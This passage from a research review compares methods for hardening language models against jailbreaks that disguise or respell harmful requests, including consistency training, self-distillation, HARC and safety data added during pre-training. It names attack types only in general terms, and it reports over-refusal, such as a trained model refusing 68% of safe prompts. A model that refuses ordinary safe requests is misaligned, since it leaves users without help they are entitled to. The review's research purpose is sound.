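where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, but the correction to it has only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. The correction can change hidden states along at most 16 directions per matrix. This was enough to make Llama refuse most safe prompts, but a selective repair might need more varied changes. Li, Wu and Liu did not test training all the weights.

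A separate model did much better at picking out harmful requests. When the researchers put Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, in front of Llama, harmful compliance fell from 37% to 10% and over-refusal rose by only 0.8 points. A model of similar size can therefore detect most of these altered requests without rejecting many clean safe ones. But the over-refusal test contained no altered safe prompts, so the classifier might flag those too.

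Step-by-step reasoning before answering also helped. It cut Qwen-3-4B's harmful compliance from 5.5% to 1.5% (from 11 to 3 of 200 requests). The model often wrote out a broken word in standard spelling and then refused. This resembles the effect of having Llama write out artificially rewritten requests in plain English, and suggests that Qwen's existing refusals work once the plain wording is in its context. The effect may not be general. An instruction to analyse the request first raised Mistral's refusal rate from 36% to 62% on 50 altered prompts, but Llama's went from 70% to 64%.

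### Matching the model's own clean answers

Developers can also train a model to answer the altered prompt with its own response to the clean one, as Aswal and Jaiswal did. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares output matching with hidden-state matching in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its altered prompts surround a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play scenario or a list of harmless requests. The paper does not describe any respelling.

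For output matching, they recorded the model's answer to each clean prompt and trained the model to give the same answer to the altered version. For hidden-state matching, they used the loss

L = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h_altered(t, l) − h_clean(t, l)‖²,

where the clean hidden states come from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because matching more positions made training unstable.

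Both methods used requests that the model refused in clean form but answered in altered form. The table gives the results for Gemini, averaged over two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

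On one of the harmful sets, Gemini complied with 67.8% of the prompts before this training and 2.9% after output matching. As in Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment, output matching prevented harmful answers much better than the hidden-state loss did, and combining the two did not help. Output matching also made Gemini refuse more harmless prompts, which Aswal and Jaiswal did not measure. Irpan and colleagues chose each model by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other settings for output matching led to fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

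The comparison favours output matching because the hidden-state loss covers so little of the text, while output matching always trains the whole response. If an alteration adds text after the request, the two prompts may share only a few final tokens or just the end marker.

The two methods were about equally good at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Hidden-state matching also slightly improved the models' scores on ordinary questions, so it does not always cause the drop in relevance that Aswal and Jaiswal saw. Their training loss compared only the direction of prompt averages, while Irpan and colleagues compared individual tokens with fixed targets, which preserves more detail.

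Irpan and colleagues also tracked how output matching changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B during the sycophancy training. The hidden states of clean and altered prompts moved further apart, even though the answers became more consistent. This is evidence against Aswal and Jaiswal's suggestion that matching outputs requires similar internal representations. But the distance can also grow if all the hidden states get longer, so reporting the angles between them would help too.

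When Irpan and colleagues used hidden-state matching to train all the layers of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, it avoided sycophancy in 64.0% of cases, compared with 60.0% when they trained only the upper half. This suggests that the failure is not confined to the later layers, although the difference is small and they did not repeat the test with harmful requests.

### Adversarial Self-Distillation

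*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) trained a student model to match the outputs of a teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, on answers that the student wrote. The student answers an altered harmful request. The teacher receives the unaltered request and the student's answer so far, and gives its probabilities for the next token. In answers that a judging model rated as harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

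Both copies process the same answer, so their predictions line up token by token even when the prompts differ in length. The student also learns to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, if the teacher would do so at that point.

The loss is KL(student ‖ teacher), the reverse of the order that Aswal and Jaiswal used. In the earlier example, where the teacher refuses with a probability of 0.95 and the student with a probability of 0.30, the loss becomes

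0.30 × ln(0.30/0.95) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.05) ≈ −0.35 + 1.85 = 1.50 nats,

compared with 0.96 in the other order. The reverse order puts most weight on continuations that the student considers likely and the teacher does not.

The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. They compared the method with distributional adversarial training, which uses fixed refusals to a wide range of attacked prompts, and circuit breakers, which push the hidden states of harmful text away from their original positions. One attack in the table repeatedly makes random character-level changes to a request, and is the closest of the tests to respelling.

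| Model and training | Requests broken by character-level attack | Requests broken by any attack | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 1% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial Self-Distillation | 0% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 0% | 47% | 42.4% |
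| Circuit breakers | 59% | 98% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial Self-Distillation | 3% | 8% | 44.0% |

Later training can therefore almost eliminate harmful answers to requests with character-level changes, at least for kinds of change that appear in the training data. Training on fixed refusals did this just as well as output matching, but output matching did better against other attacks, especially those that reworded the request.

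Self-distillation also made refusals persist deeper into a response. The researchers forced the two trained Qwen models to begin with part of a harmful answer. Within eight forced tokens, the model trained on fixed refusals no longer refused directly, and usually stopped or produced broken text instead. The self-distilled model refused or deflected more often than the other model at every length they tested.

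The training also caused severe over-refusal. The self-distilled Qwen refused 68% of safe prompts containing words with a second, dangerous meaning, compared with 8% for the original. In one case, it called ending a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. The model no longer failed when dangerous words were misspelled, but it seems to have become too sensitive to the words themselves. The training already included a loss that kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. After one round of training, Llama answered 75.6% of the safe prompts with this loss and none without it.

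Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not train a version that matched hidden states instead of outputs. Circuit breakers did much worse on character-level changes. However, they use a different hidden-state objective and came from a release that others had trained, so the comparison is weak evidence about hidden-state matching.

### Linking recognised harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to train particular directions in the hidden states. It builds on their finding that a model can register harm without refusing. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

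L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal),

where each p is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the corresponding direction, and m is the minimum similarity that training aims for. If m is 0.3 and a prompt scores 0.4 for harm but only 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.2, and training raises the refusal score. For harmless prompts, training penalises positive scores in either direction. HARC applies the loss at a few late layers, 25–28 in Llama-3.1-8B, and uses a similar loss on the answer.

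HARC also uses two losses on the outputs. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original. Its results therefore can't be attributed to hidden-state training alone.

The table compares HARC with supervised training on the same prompts, using four ways of disguising harmful requests.

| Model and training | Average harmful compliance | Requests disguised as code | Over-refusal on XSTest |
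|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Supervised training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Supervised training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC made both models safer and reduced over-refusal, so stronger safety training does not have to make models refuse more harmless requests. Chua and colleagues argue that comparing HARC with the supervised version isolates the effect of linking harm to refusal, because both used the same training prompts. But the supervised version lacked the loss that preserves harmless answers, which could account for much of the difference in over-refusal. A version of HARC with both output losses and no hidden-state loss would show how much the link itself contributes.

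Requests disguised as code, which had scored low for both harm and refusal, improved least. Chua and colleagues say that such prompts give the loss almost nothing to amplify, because its gradient grows with the part of the hidden state that lies along each direction. This is not how the gradient of a cosine behaves. If θ is the angle between the hidden state h and a direction, the gradient of cos θ with respect to h has length

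(sin θ) / ‖h‖,

which is greatest at right angles. A prompt that scores near zero would therefore get a strong training signal if it were in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no such prompts, and what HARC learned from ordinary harmful requests did not carry over to prompts that the model barely registered as harmful. Adding code-like requests to the training data would test this.

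Chua and colleagues did not test respelled requests. HARC might help if the model still registers the harm in them, as Aswal and Jaiswal's probes suggest it does in the middle layers. It would probably help less if respelling weakens that signal early on. Someone with access to the weights can also undo HARC's repair by training on about 160 harmful examples.

Outside Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment, the best evidence that matching outputs works better than matching hidden states is the Gemini result, which concerns added text rather than respelling. The two methods did equally well on sycophancy, so matching outputs isn't always better. HARC suggests that changing a few relevant directions may work better than making whole hidden states similar, but it also uses output losses, so it's unclear how much changing those directions contributes.

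### Safety during pre-training

If safety training is shallow because it comes last, putting safety into pre-training should help. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Depending on the model, they introduced special safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained another model only on safe text.

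The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses. Some versions also had a tag scattered through harmful text. A search can then make generated answers safer by dropping candidate continuations when the model gives the tag a high probability. After pre-training, the researchers gave the models the same instruction and safety training.

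With ordinary generation, the models that received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pre-training were the safest. After further training on mathematics, a 20% start worked best, and with the tag-based search, starting at the beginning did. The earliest start was therefore not always the safest, which suggests that lateness is not the whole problem. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe with ordinary generation, even though it also went through the usual safety training afterwards. Removing harmful text from pre-training was therefore no substitute for teaching the model about it.

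Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But more data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. Early safety data did not noticeably harm general ability. Average scores on standard benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started earliest scored highest. Models that started early also answered slightly more harmless requests under ordinary generation.

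Sam and colleagues trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text at the first, 13th and last layers. Separation was clearest in the last layer, and starting earlier improved it, especially with the tags. But under ordinary generation, the models with the clearest separation were not the safest, so here too better probe results did not mean more refusals. They did not use the probes to compare clean and perturbed versions of the same text. They also tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a request to provoke compliance, and found that starting at 20% or 60% made the models more resistant only with the tag-based search. They did not report tests with respelled requests.

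*Beyond Safe Data* proposes teaching a model during pre-training to check the safety of text as it goes along. A small classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and the researchers insert the label into the training text. They add an end marker after each unsafe label so the model learns to stop. Later training uses the same labels inside answers and adds a label for the user's request at the beginning.

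One experiment compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on data with safety labels resisted adversarial suffixes and forced harmful openings better than a conventionally trained model and a model whose pre-training data had been filtered and rewritten. It also kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning. However, the labels were in both the pre-training and the later training data, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the benefit came from pre-training.

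The researchers also built an artificial world to study where harmful abilities come from. The training text describes which invented medical compounds cause which outcomes in this world. Asking what a compound does always counts as harmless, but asking which compound would cause a dangerous outcome counts as harmful. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this text.

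With all harmful examples removed, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when the researchers forced the first word or label of its answer, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had apparently learned from safe examples how to reason from outcomes to compounds, then applied this to dangerous ones. Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. With safety labels, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75.0%.

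The experiment shows, in a controlled setting, abilities extending beyond the training data, which is part of Wei and colleagues' explanation for why refusals don't extend as far. But the models were very small, and their world had only one rule for what counted as harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* does not describe any respelling attacks, and its main results concern answers and safety classification, not changes across layers. A respelling test would also have to check the model's safety labels, because a model that misreads a request could label it safe and answer it.
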